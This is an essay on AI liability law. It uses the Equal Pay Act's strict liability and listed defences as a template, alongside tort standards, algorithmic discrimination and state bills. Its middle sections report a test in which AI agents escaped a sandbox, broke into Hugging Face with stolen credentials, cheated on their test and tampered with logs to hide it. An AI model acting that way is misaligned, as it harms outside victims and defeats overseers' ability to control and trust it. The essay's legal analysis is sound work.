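# The Equal Pay Act's strict liability and listed defences as a model for AI liability rules that need no proof of intent

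## The Equal Pay Act and the terms of liability law

The Equal Pay Act is a United States federal law that requires employers to pay men and women the same wage for equal work. Congress passed it as an amendment to the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, which covers minimum wages and overtime, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 June 1963. History.com's *Equal Pay Act* (2017) describes it as one of the first American laws against sex discrimination at work. An employer that violates the Act is liable even if no one meant to discriminate, unless it proves one of the four defences listed in the statute. A legislature might use the same approach for harms from AI systems, where intent is often hard to prove.

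### What Congress enacted

The core provision of the *Equal Pay Act of 1963* (Department of Labor, 1963), 29 U.S.C. § 206(d)(1), bars an employer from paying workers of one sex at a lower rate than workers of the other sex for equal work in the same establishment. Work is equal when the jobs require equal skill, effort and responsibility and the working conditions are similar. A difference in pay is still lawful if it comes from a seniority system, a merit system, a system that measures earnings by the quantity or quality of production, or "any other factor other than sex".

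Suppose a laboratory employs two technicians who do equal work. The man earns $60,000 a year and the woman $54,000. If she sues, he is her comparator, the employee of the other sex doing equal work whose pay the court compares with hers. She has to prove the two salaries and that the work is equal, but not why she is paid less. The laboratory has to prove the reason, which must fall under one of the four headings. It might prove that its pay scale adds a fixed sum for each year of service and he has served longer, that pay follows written appraisals and his were better, or that it pays by the sample and he analyses more of them. Under the fourth heading, it might prove that he receives a night-shift supplement open to anyone who works nights. If it cannot prove a reason under any of the headings, it is liable, even if the managers who set the two salaries never considered sex.

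The fourth exception is the Act's catch-all defence. Seyfarth Shaw's *Developments in Equal Pay Litigation 2026* (2026), an annual survey by an American law firm, reports that it is the most often litigated defence and that judges disagree about how much it covers.

A laboratory that loses must raise the woman's salary. It cannot cut the man's to $54,000 instead, because the same sentence of the statute forbids an employer to reduce anyone's wage in order to comply. It also owes her the past shortfall and, by default, an equal amount on top, which together come to $12,000 for each year of underpayment. It must pay her lawyer's reasonable fee as well.

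Many of these rules come from the older wage statute. The Act treats the missing $6,000 as unpaid minimum wages or overtime. An employer that pays less than the minimum wage owes the difference regardless of intent, and Congress applied the same rule to unequal pay. The wage statute also requires employers to keep records of pay and working conditions, so the party that must explain a pay gap also holds the records. Executives and professionals are exempt from the minimum-wage rule but can still bring equal-pay claims.

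Congress justified the Act by the effects of unequal pay. The Act's declaration of purpose states that wage differentials based on sex depress living standards, keep the country from making full use of its labour, provoke disputes, burden commerce and give some firms an unfair advantage over others. The list does not include employers' motives. According to EBSCO's *Equal Pay Act of 1963*, the few opponents feared that claimants would use the law to harass businesses, or that it would lead to demands for "comparable worth", meaning equal pay for different jobs of similar value. Paul Findley, a congressman from Illinois, worried that some employers would hire fewer women if they had to pay them as much as men. Supporters replied that the Act was very narrow and applied only where men and women did virtually identical jobs under the same conditions.

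The Equal Pay Act is narrower than Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the general federal law against employment discrimination, which Congress passed a year later. According to Seyfarth Shaw's comparison of the two, Title VII also covers race, colour, religion and national origin, lets claimants compare themselves with employees at other sites, and applies a looser test of similarity than "equal work". In return for the Equal Pay Act's narrower reach, its claimants don't have to prove anything about the employer's state of mind.

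### Four standards of liability

Tort law, which provides remedies for harm that one person does to another, has several standards for what a claimant must prove about the defendant's mind or conduct. The most demanding is intent-based liability, which requires proof that the defendant acted on purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) gives the example of someone who deliberately punches a bystander and may owe the bystander's dental bills.

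Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. The claimant need not prove intent, but must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and was careless, and that the carelessness was a sufficiently direct cause of an injury. A driver who causes a fatal collision while looking at a phone is negligent, even though they meant no harm.

Strict liability is liability for a harm without proof of intent or carelessness, though some defences may remain. The usual modern example is the seller of a defective product, who must compensate an injured buyer however careful the seller was. The Congressional Research Service reports that courts impose this liability partly because a business can often bear or insure against the loss more easily than the person it injures. Under the nineteenth-century English rule in Rylands v. Fletcher, people who collect something dangerous on their land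 must pay if it escapes and does damage. *Strict and absolute Liability* (2022), a set of Indian teaching notes, describes a landowner whose artificial lakes burst their embankments in the heaviest rain in memory and swept away a neighbour's four bridges. The landowner had a defence because the court attributed the accident to an act of God, and so was not liable.

Absolute liability is strict liability with no defence once the claimant has proved the harm and its cause. In *M.C. Mehta & Anr v. Union of India & Ors* (1986), a case about an oleum gas leak from an industrial plant, the Supreme Court of India held that an enterprise in a hazardous industry must compensate everyone it harms, even if it took all reasonable care. The judges regarded Rylands as a rule from an age before modern industry. They reasoned that the law lets a company run a dangerous business for profit on condition that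 the company absorbs the cost of accidents as an overhead.

The technician's claim would depend on different facts under each standard. If the law required intent, she would have to prove that someone at the laboratory chose to pay her less because she is a woman, probably from emails that the laboratory holds. Under a negligence rule, she would have to prove that a careful employer would have noticed the gap and closed it. Under absolute liability, proof of the two salaries and the equal work would be enough, and the laboratory would owe her the $6,000 even if her colleague had twenty more years of service under a genuine seniority scale.

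The Equal Pay Act imposes a form of strict liability, because an employee need not prove that the employer intended to discriminate. In *Rizo v. Yovino* (2020), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, repeated an earlier description of the Act as creating "a type of strict liability". The qualification "a type of" is fair because the employer's reasons matter a great deal, whereas a seller's reasons never matter in a product case. The statute still refers to discrimination "on the basis of sex", and the catch-all defence depends on whether something else explains the pay gap. In effect, the law presumes that sex explains the gap and leaves the employer to prove another explanation.

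The four defences do not include reasonable care. If a laboratory paid a consultant to audit its salaries every year and the consultant missed the technician's $6,000 pay gap, the laboratory would still be liable to her. AI companies facing a law modelled on the Act would probably ask for a reasonable care defence first. Adding that defence would make the law a negligence statute under which the defendant must prove it took reasonable care.

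Disparate impact liability also requires no proof of intent and is easy to confuse with liability under the Act. It applies to a neutral practice that harms a protected group disproportionately and lacks sufficient justification. Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, explain how it works under Title VII. The claimant must identify a particular employment practice and show that it causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and the claimant can still win by pointing to a less exclusionary alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. Under the Act, the technician need not identify a practice or gather statistics about women in general, because her case rests on her own salary and her comparator's. The employer's defences also differ, since business necessity is an open standard that a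 court applies case by case, whereas the Act lists the defences available.

Disparate impact also faces political pressure that equal pay does not. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion on whether disparate impact liability under Title VII is constitutional. Kim and Eisler report that the administration has indicated it will stop pursuing these claims, although a later administration could resume them.

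### Defences and burdens of proof

An affirmative defence is a ground for escaping liability that the defendant must raise and prove. If the laboratory argues that the two technicians do different work, it is only denying the woman's claim, and she has to prove that the work is equal. If it argues that the man earns more because of seniority, it accepts her facts for the sake of argument and must prove a further fact of its own. The U.S. Supreme Court treated the Act's four exceptions as affirmative defences in Corning Glass Works v. Brennan in 1974, and the lower courts have followed. They are also listed defences, meaning that the statute allows no others.

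The prima facie case is the set of facts a claimant must prove before the defendant has to answer. The Ninth Circuit has described an equal-pay claim as having only two steps. The employee establishes the prima facie case, and the employer must then show an affirmative defence. The employee does not also have to prove that the employer's explanation is a pretext.

The meaning of "must show" depends on which of two burdens the law assigns. The burden of production is the duty to bring some evidence on a point. *Section 6 Persuasion and Production* (2011), a passage from a handbook of administrative law, explains that a party who brings too little evidence loses the point as a matter of law, before anyone weighs the facts. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the court, and the party that carries it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

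Suppose the laboratory's manager testifies that the man earns more because he has been there longer, but offers no other evidence. That may meet a burden of production. It is much less likely to meet a burden of persuasion, because the court will want to know whether the laboratory had a seniority system and applied it to both technicians, and whether the extra years account for the whole $6,000. Under the Act, the employer carries the burden of persuasion, as Seyfarth Shaw confirms in its survey of current law.

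Who has the burden of proof matters most when evidence is missing. Hay and Spier explain in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* that a claimant with the burden loses when nobody brings evidence that the disputed event occurred, while a defendant with the burden loses unless someone brings evidence that it did not occur. A laboratory that has lost its pay records therefore loses the case if the technician can prove her side of it. The burden could decide a large share of disputes about AI systems, because even their makers may be unable to explain how they behave.

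### Developers and deployers

The obvious defendant under the Act is the employer who sets the wage. With an AI system, there are usually at least two possible defendants, the developer and the deployer. A developer is a company that trains or substantially modifies an AI model. A deployer is a company or person that uses an AI system in its own activities or services. A firm that trains a model to read medical scans is a developer, and a hospital that reads scans with it is a deployer. If the hospital substantially changes the model by retraining it on its own patients' data, the hospital also becomes a developer.

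Legislatures already use this vocabulary, though their definitions vary. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates automated technology that influences decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care, with duties that begin on 1 January 2027. Under the law, developers are companies that build or sell such technology, or that intentionally and substantially modify a system so that the law covers it. An earlier developer no longer counts as one if an unaffiliated company alters the system in a way that changes its intended use. In the European Union's AI Act, the nearest term to developer is "provider", which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines to include anyone who has a system developed and markets it under their own name. The EU's "deployer" is a person or body using a system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional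 use. Yesiltuna (2026) reports that "deployer" had appeared in EU legislation only once before the AI Act, in a non-binding recital to a directive on payment services.

The Act barely addresses cases with two possible defendants. It forbids trade unions to cause an employer to discriminate, so Congress had considered outsiders who push an employer into breaking the rule, but it gave no formula for dividing liability. Colorado has one for discrimination suits over automated decisions. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, reports that the state divides liability among developers and deployers according to their relative fault. This brings back the question of who behaved badly, which the Act's design mostly avoids.

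### The question for AI law

A law on AI harms might adapt the Act's pattern, in which the legislature defines a harm in advance, the claimant proves the harm without proving the reason for it, and the defendant pays unless it can prove a defence from a closed list. No published proposal appears to use the Act as a template for AI. One of the nearest, an article from the Washington think tank Brookings, calls on Congress to pass a new disparate impact law covering any use of AI that affects people's rights and opportunities. Others favour ordinary strict or product liability, including the legal scholars Vladeck and Morgan, whose work is summarised in *Acting with AI* (2026).

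Some AI harms are much like the technician's. If a bank's model quotes a woman a higher interest rate than a man with the same finances, he can serve as her comparator with little adjustment. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files, comparing that customer with another proves very little, so the law needs another test for whether the outcome was wrongful. A legislature would have to replace all three specific defences, because they describe ways of setting pay. The catch-all defence, "any other factor other than sex", is also hard to adapt. It makes sense because sex is the one forbidden reason, and the employer can escape liability by proving a different one. When an agent deletes files, there is no single forbidden reason for the defendant to rule out.

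## Why intent is hard to prove when an AI system causes harm

If the technician had to prove intent, she would struggle because the laboratory holds the emails she would need as evidence. When an AI system causes harm, such evidence may not exist, because nobody at the company made the choice that caused it. Prosecutors faced this problem in a series of hacking incidents in 2026. Discrimination lawyers had already faced it with software that screens job applicants and tenants.

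### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, a group of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks through many steps of their own, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from the outside world. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. According to OpenAI, they had reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to their test. The Californian broadcaster KQED points out that the agents had instructions to hack but none to leave the test or enter another company's servers.

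Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and about 700 took part in the intrusion, according to Liu (2026) in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. Tucker (2026) recounts in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* that Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during testing, and that Meta and Google reported incidents of their own.

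The main federal hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA). Its central offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. The Justice Department's charging policy, quoted in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. If a client cancels a consultant's contract without telling her and she logs in to the client's server the next day, she has no authorisation but has not committed the crime.

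A prosecutor who charged OpenAI would therefore need to find an employee with that knowledge, because American courts usually convict a company by attributing an employee's acts and state of mind to it. Such an employee is hard to identify. An engineer who launched the test meant the agents to break into practice targets and may never have thought about Hugging Face. A colleague who should have been watching the logs may have been careless, but that would not prove knowledge. An executive who approved the testing might have known that the models were dangerous without knowing that they would enter this network. Some courts have pooled what different employees knew, as the federal appeals court in Boston did in United States v. Bank of New England in 1987. Pooling would help the prosecutor only if the employees' combined knowledge amounted to awareness of the intrusion, and OpenAI maintains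 that it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, days later.

The agents come closest to having the state of mind that the CFAA describes. Painter testified that they worked out ways to cheat on the tests and then spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. If a human hacker had done that, a jury could treat the concealment as evidence of guilty knowledge. But a prosecutor cannot charge an agent, and no settled rule attributes an agent's apparent purposes to the company that runs it. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that even if an agent acts intentionally, its intent will be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies".

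Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that if they replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the incident, the result would read like an indictment that contained the defendant's confession. If 700 employees had broken into Hugging Face in the course of their work, prosecutors could have tried to attribute those employees' knowledge to OpenAI. A company can apparently reduce its exposure to criminal liability by giving the same work to software.

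Ohm's substitution does not prove that OpenAI committed a crime under existing law, because the word "employee" implies a human mind, which the real case lacks. Rather than rely on the substitution, Ohm asked for new legislation and urged senators to consider strict liability when agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face breach would probably fall outside all three categories.

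Federal officials have shown little interest in bringing a test case. Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not look to the CFAA as it stands. Kash Patel, the FBI director, told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue people who create rogue models intending to commit a crime. Under that approach, the four companies face little risk of prosecution, since no one has produced evidence that they built their models to break into other people's networks.

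### Knowledge and recklessness

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argues that only the first company to have such an incident could say it didn't know what its agents might do. After a second, third or fourth incident, Kajunju says, another one is "at a minimum knowing". Some evidence supports this view. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's own investigation found evidence that its training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour behind the breach. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

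Still, a company can know that something of the kind will happen without knowing that it is happening. A construction firm that builds fifty towers can be nearly certain that somebody will get hurt, but few people would say it knowingly injured the worker who fell. The Justice Department's policy is about the particular access, so general awareness that agents sometimes escape may not be enough. Kajunju's argument is strongest when a company repeats the same test, with the same hole in the sandbox, after agents have already got through it. But it doesn't help the first victim. The common law long had a similar rule for dogs, known as the "one free bite" rule, under which owners were often liable only once they knew the animal was vicious.

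Recklessness, which means consciously taking a serious and unjustified risk, fits the reported facts better. Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an investigation of OpenAI, called it reckless that testing continued after the company had detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the situation to owning a tiger and leaving its cage unlocked, though he was not sure the models deserved the comparison. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly.

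Two neighbouring provisions of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act cover people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation and cause damage. One requires that they caused the damage recklessly, and the other requires no fault as to the damage. Neither fits the Hugging Face case, which lacks intentional access. Congress could amend the law so that reckless testing was enough. A prosecutor would then have to prove that somebody at the company saw the risk and went ahead anyway, and would again have to look for evidence in the company's emails.

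Civil claims can run into the same obstacle. On 29 September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, which applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes someone else to access it. The nonprofit also relies on a section of the state's Civil Code, in force since January 2026. The section, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that it "autonomously caused the harm". Even without that defence available to OpenAI, the nonprofit must still prove the knowledge that the computer crime law requires. Presumably this is why it also alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, a claim in the headline of Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before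 Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

California's suit, which the attorney general filed on 16 November, is easier to prove. It relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, and it argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models that it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The alleged knowledge concerns the models and the sandbox, so a state can prove it from a company's internal safety reports without showing that anyone knew about Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. That may be a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but it will make it harder for any of those laboratories to claim ignorance in later cases.

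### Discrimination that nobody intended

A hiring model can disadvantage women even if the people who build and use it don't intend to. Suppose a laboratory trains a model on ten years of its own hiring records and uses it to rank new applicants. Its managers hired 30 of every 100 men who applied and 15 of every 100 equally qualified women. The engineer who builds the model deletes the column that records sex. Qualifications don't explain the gap in hiring, so the model predicts past decisions more accurately if it uses other details associated with being a woman, such as a career break or a degree from a women's college. It then gives new applicants with those details lower scores. The managers who preferred men may have retired, the engineer wanted accurate predictions, and the personnel officer who reads the ranking sees only a list of names.

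Something similar happened at Amazon, which trained a recruiting tool on ten years of résumés from a mostly male workforce and discovered in 2015 that the tool was marking women down. *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI*, by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (an American coalition that campaigns for disparate impact law), describes a health-care algorithm whose designers used past spending as a measure of medical need. American hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill those patients were. Bias can also come from an omission rather than from past decisions. SafeRent, a company that scores prospective tenants, did not account for housing vouchers, which pay about 73% of a holder's rent. Its scores therefore counted against voucher holders, who are disproportionately Black and Hispanic. SafeRent settled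 the resulting lawsuit for almost $2.3 million.

If the law required proof of intent when an AI system causes harm, a court would first have to decide whose intent to examine. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, lists the people whose intent might matter: the many people whose past decisions make up the training data, the developers who chose the data and tested the system, and the users who applied it in ways the developers may not have foreseen. The relevant group can change from one use to the next, because a system may draw on different components and datasets each time it runs.

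Even proof of knowledge would not establish intent here. The Supreme Court has held that a government does not violate the Constitution's equal protection clause merely because it knows that its policy will burden one group more than another. It must have adopted the policy at least partly for that reason. The Harvard chapter notes that if an employee saw that a recruiting tool was choosing more men, that would not make an accidental bias intentional. Kajunju's argument about repeated hacks would fail under this test, however many incidents there had been.

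Claimants sometimes accuse the makers of an algorithm of intentional discrimination. In June 2022 the federal government alleged that Meta had intentionally discriminated by race in designing and using the software that chose which Facebook users saw housing advertisements. Meta quickly agreed to add a second system that rebalanced the results, so no court ruled on whether such design choices amount to intent. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's screening platform and was rejected every time. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination because there were too few signs of intent, but let his disparate impact claims go ahead. By July 2025 the judge had provisionally allowed other older applicants to join the age claim.

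### Texas and the federal retreat

Mobley's case survived because Title VII and similar statutes allow claims that need no proof of intent. Texas's AI law, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), which took effect on 1 January 2026, has no such provision. It forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class, and it provides that a disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove that intent. Only the state attorney general can enforce it. Against the laboratory's hiring model, the attorney general could use the skewed rankings as evidence but would also need some sign that a person wanted the model to exclude women. The rule protects developers from liability for statistical differences they neither chose nor foresaw, but it also means TRAIGA will rarely reach the kind of discrimination Amazon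 found in its tool.

The federal government has also moved away from disparate impact law. The doctrine goes back to Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971), in which the Supreme Court applied Title VII to practices that are fair in form but discriminatory in operation, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it as far as the law allows. The Justice Department then repealed its own disparate impact regulations without taking public comment, according to *When Machines Discriminate* (The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, 2026). *Disparate Impact Shift May Prevent EEOC Action On AI Bias* (Ottaway, 2025) reports that experts expected the order to stifle action by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, and to leave workplace AI to the states and private claimants.

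An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so private claimants like Mobley can still sue, but their position is less secure than it was. The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026 addressed the constitutional question, and the Supreme Court had already raised doubts in Ricci v. DeStefano in 2009. In that case a city threw out the results of a promotion exam because they differed sharply by race, and the Court held that doing so was itself unlawful discrimination. A company that adjusts its model to narrow a racial gap might face a similar claim.

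Scholars also disagree about how much the doctrine could do in more favourable conditions. Banks (2026), writing in the Stanford Law Review Online, argues that AI may reinforce group inequalities in ways that current doctrine is poorly equipped to handle. The Harvard chapter gives one reason for this. An employer can defend a model as a business necessity because its designers built it to predict something the business wants. Kim and Eisler reply that a lack of information has hindered claimants more than gaps in the law, and that algorithms make disparities easier to expose than human decisions do. Mobley's case suggests they are partly right, since it took a judge's order to oblige Workday to list its customers.

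### Black boxes and risky agents

Yavar Bathaee, a lawyer and legal scholar, described the general difficulty in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018). Lawyers can investigate why a person acted by questioning them and reading what they wrote. But a complex machine-learning system may reach its decision through so many small numerical steps that even its developers cannot reconstruct a reason, which leaves courts with no evidence of intent to examine. According to the Harvard chapter, Bathaee would replace intent tests for such systems with tests such as negligence or strict liability, depending on the risk. Where people supervise a system closely or can see how it works, he would keep the ordinary intent tests, relaxing them only as supervision and transparency decline. That seems right for a hiring tool whose developer deliberately gives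 women lower scores, because a court can read the developer's instructions.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that the main problem is that present AI systems do not have intentions in the way people do, rather than that their intentions are hidden. A law that makes liability depend on intent could therefore shield anyone who acts through such a system from liability. They would instead judge the people and companies that design, deploy and use AI by objective standards of conduct and risk, whatever anyone intended. Nobody would then have to settle whether the agents that broke into Hugging Face "knew" what they were doing. Ayres and Balkin also argue that a company should not owe a lower duty of care because it has replaced a human agent with an artificial one. Ohm's word-replacement test relies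 on this principle.

### Why dropping intent is not enough

These arguments support removing intent from what a claimant must prove, but they do not show what should replace it. Negligence does not require intent. Hugging Face could ask whether a careful developer would have run thousands of agents in that sandbox with that monitoring, and the answer would not depend on anyone's state of mind. Disparate impact does not require intent either, as Mobley's surviving claims show. Anyone who wants strict liability modelled on the Equal Pay Act still has to explain why a developer should pay even if it took every reasonable precaution.

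That reason is easy to find for equal pay. The laboratory still has the $6,000 it should have paid the technician, and having a careful payroll department doesn't entitle it to keep the money. With AI harms, the developer seldom gains what the victim loses. OpenAI did not receive whatever money the breach cost Hugging Face. A legislature would therefore need another reason, perhaps the Indian Supreme Court's principle that a dangerous business should bear the cost of its accidents, or a prediction that strict liability would make developers safer.

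Carelessness by an AI company is hard to prove. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents establish how careful such a company has to be. Most of the evidence also sits inside the company. More evidence than usual was available after the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI published a technical report and outside groups investigated. Even so, California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas largely with material that was already public. A customer whose files an agent has deleted would have far less evidence. But a legislature could address this problem within negligence law by shifting the burden of proof to the developer, so strict liability is justified only if careful developers should pay too.

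## AI liability proposals that do not require intent

Legislators and campaigners have drafted laws that would make AI companies pay for harm nobody meant to cause. Some would make even careful developers pay. Holding AI companies liable for harm appeals even to opponents of new regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators liable for what they build. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, think existing liability law can do this without new rules.

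The people drafting new laws doubt it, but they disagree about which harms to cover and what should excuse a company. The Hugging Face breach is a convenient test of their proposals because the victim was an outsider, nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended the intrusion, and the damage was far short of a catastrophe.

### The ARCH Act

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from technology, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act), a model bill for state legislatures. The bill classifies developing, training and releasing a frontier AI model as an abnormally dangerous activity. American courts put blasting with explosives in the same category, and people who blast are liable for the damage however careful they were. The bill defines a frontier developer as a company that has used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic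 operations in a training run, a figure each state could adjust, and that controls a model capable of catastrophic harm.

The bill defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage within twelve months, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. It adds up the deaths and injuries that one developer's models cause over any twelve months, so 100 unconnected deaths would count. A bereaved family relying on that rule would have to prove 99 other deaths as well as its own loss. If the total were only 99, the family could sue only under other laws, such as negligence, which the bill leaves in place. Hugging Face would almost certainly have to sue under those other laws too.

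The bill's findings justify making careful developers pay on the grounds that reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk and that neither victims nor deployers could absorb or insure against losses of this size. In a one-page summary, the Future of Life Institute (2026) adds that strict liability would push developers to make models safe before release. The findings' argument is strongest if some danger remains after every reasonable precaution, because someone must then bear the cost and the developer chose to run the risk. But the largest losses might also be more than a developer could pay, and the bill does not require developers to carry insurance.

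The ARCH Act rules out some defences but does not list any that a developer may use. It is no defence that the model acted autonomously, behaved unexpectedly or had an intent of its own. The bill is less strict than the "absolute liability" label under which the institute publishes it. A company is not liable if its contribution to the model was too remote from the harm, and a developer that releases a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, is liable only for reasonably foreseeable harm within five years. The bill also borrows the common law's category of abnormally dangerous activities, for which the common law has often excused a defendant when the claimant knowingly accepted the danger. A court could decide that this defence also applies under the bill. Congress avoided this kind of uncertainty in the Equal Pay Act by naming the defences.

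Deployers are exempt, and the bill voids contracts that would make them reimburse a developer. A second model bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, does not exempt deployers and also covers smaller harms. It treats a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer, so a claimant must show that the model was defective. A court would decide this by considering whether people could monitor and stop the model, how well the developer had secured it and how thoroughly the developer had tested it before release. These factors largely concern the developer's care, so a developer that had done well on all of them would have a good chance of winning, whatever the law called its liability.

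The second bill contains one defence much like those in the Equal Pay Act. A developer is not liable if someone else substantially altered the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and the alteration caused the harm. The developer has the burden of persuasion on both points. Routine fine-tuning (further training to adapt a model to a task) does not count as a substantial alteration.

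### Judging an AI system as if it were a person

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Weil has argued for strict liability since at least 2024, partly because courts deciding negligence claims usually ask whether the defendant omitted a particular precaution. If nobody knows how to make an advanced model reliably safe, a claimant may be unable to name a precaution that would have prevented the harm. The court is also unlikely to ask whether a careful company would have built the model at all.

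A New York bill, A8833, would fill the gap that Weil describes. According to the automated summary in BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025), the bill applies to models that cost more than $100 million and exceed a threshold of computing power. Their developers would be strictly liable for injuries to non-users if the system's conduct would have been negligence, an intentional tort or a crime had a human done the same. Liability would also require that neither the user nor any intermediary who modified the model intended or reasonably anticipated that conduct. A related bill introduced in Rhode Island in 2025 also concerns injuries to non-users.

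Suppose a travel agency tells an AI agent to find cheap flights, and the agent logs in to a stranger's account and spends his loyalty points. A human employee who did that would commit theft. Because the agency had no reason to expect it, the developer would owe the stranger the value of the points, even if it had tested the agent for months. Employers are similarly liable for torts their employees commit at work, however carefully they hired them. The proposed rule also turns Paul Ohm's exercise of replacing "AI agent" with "employee" into a legal test.

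The bill would also let a court presume an AI system's mental state without proof that the software has a mind. The court would compare the system's actions with what a human might do in similar circumstances and presume the corresponding mental state, which the other side could rebut. If agents tampered with logs to hide what they had done, for example, the court could draw the same conclusion it would draw about a human hacker.

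According to BillTrack50's summary, a developer can defend itself by proving either that the system met the standard of care for humans doing the same job or that the incident was a "capabilities failure". The latter apparently means that the system fell short of its task in a way that would not amount to negligence or intentional harm. Both defences concern what happened when the system acted, so a good testing programme is not a defence by itself.

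A8833 might not help Hugging Face much, even though Hugging Face was not using OpenAI's agents and breaking into its servers would have been a crime for a human. OpenAI was both the developer and the user. If OpenAI as the user could reasonably have anticipated the attack, strict liability would not apply, at least on the summary's wording. California's allegation that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" would then help OpenAI escape liability under A8833, although it would support a negligence claim. The bill seems to be written for developers that sell their models to others, and it would need a separate rule for developers that use their own.

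A8833 has made little progress since a member introduced it in June 2025. The Assembly referred it to the science and technology committee in January 2026. If it does not pass before New York's two-year legislative session ends at the end of 2026, a sponsor will have to introduce it again.

### Chatbots as consumer products

New Jersey's bill A5607 would protect users rather than third parties. Assembly members Cody Miller, Marisa Sweeney and Joe Danielsen introduced it on 5 October 2026. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) reports that it would classify chatbots as consumer products and require providers to ensure that using them does not injure the user. A provider could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable care. The bill covers businesses that distribute chatbots or make them available, so a shop that puts another company's model on its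 website might be liable alongside the developer.

Read literally, that duty goes further than ordinary product liability. A knife maker doesn't have to pay every cook who cuts a finger, because a sharp knife is not defective. But if a chatbot accurately explains how to change a car's brake pads and the user drops the wheel on his foot, using the chatbot has in some sense led to an injury. A court would probably limit the duty by either requiring a defect or defining causation narrowly. A legislature that wanted more predictable results could list the circumstances in which a provider does not have to pay.

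The bill draws on a model law by three advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay. The Assembly's public safety committee approved it on 19 October by five votes to one, with one abstention. In mid-November it was before the appropriations committee. Users could sue for their actual losses and legal fees, and each violation of the bill's specified requirements could bring a civil penalty of $5,000.

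Another New Jersey bill, A5090, would fine generative AI platforms $20,000 for each failure to prevent certain harmful conduct, including offences involving children. Unlike the previous bill, it would give a defence to companies that made reasonable efforts. A5090 has been in committee since May.

### Proposals in Congress

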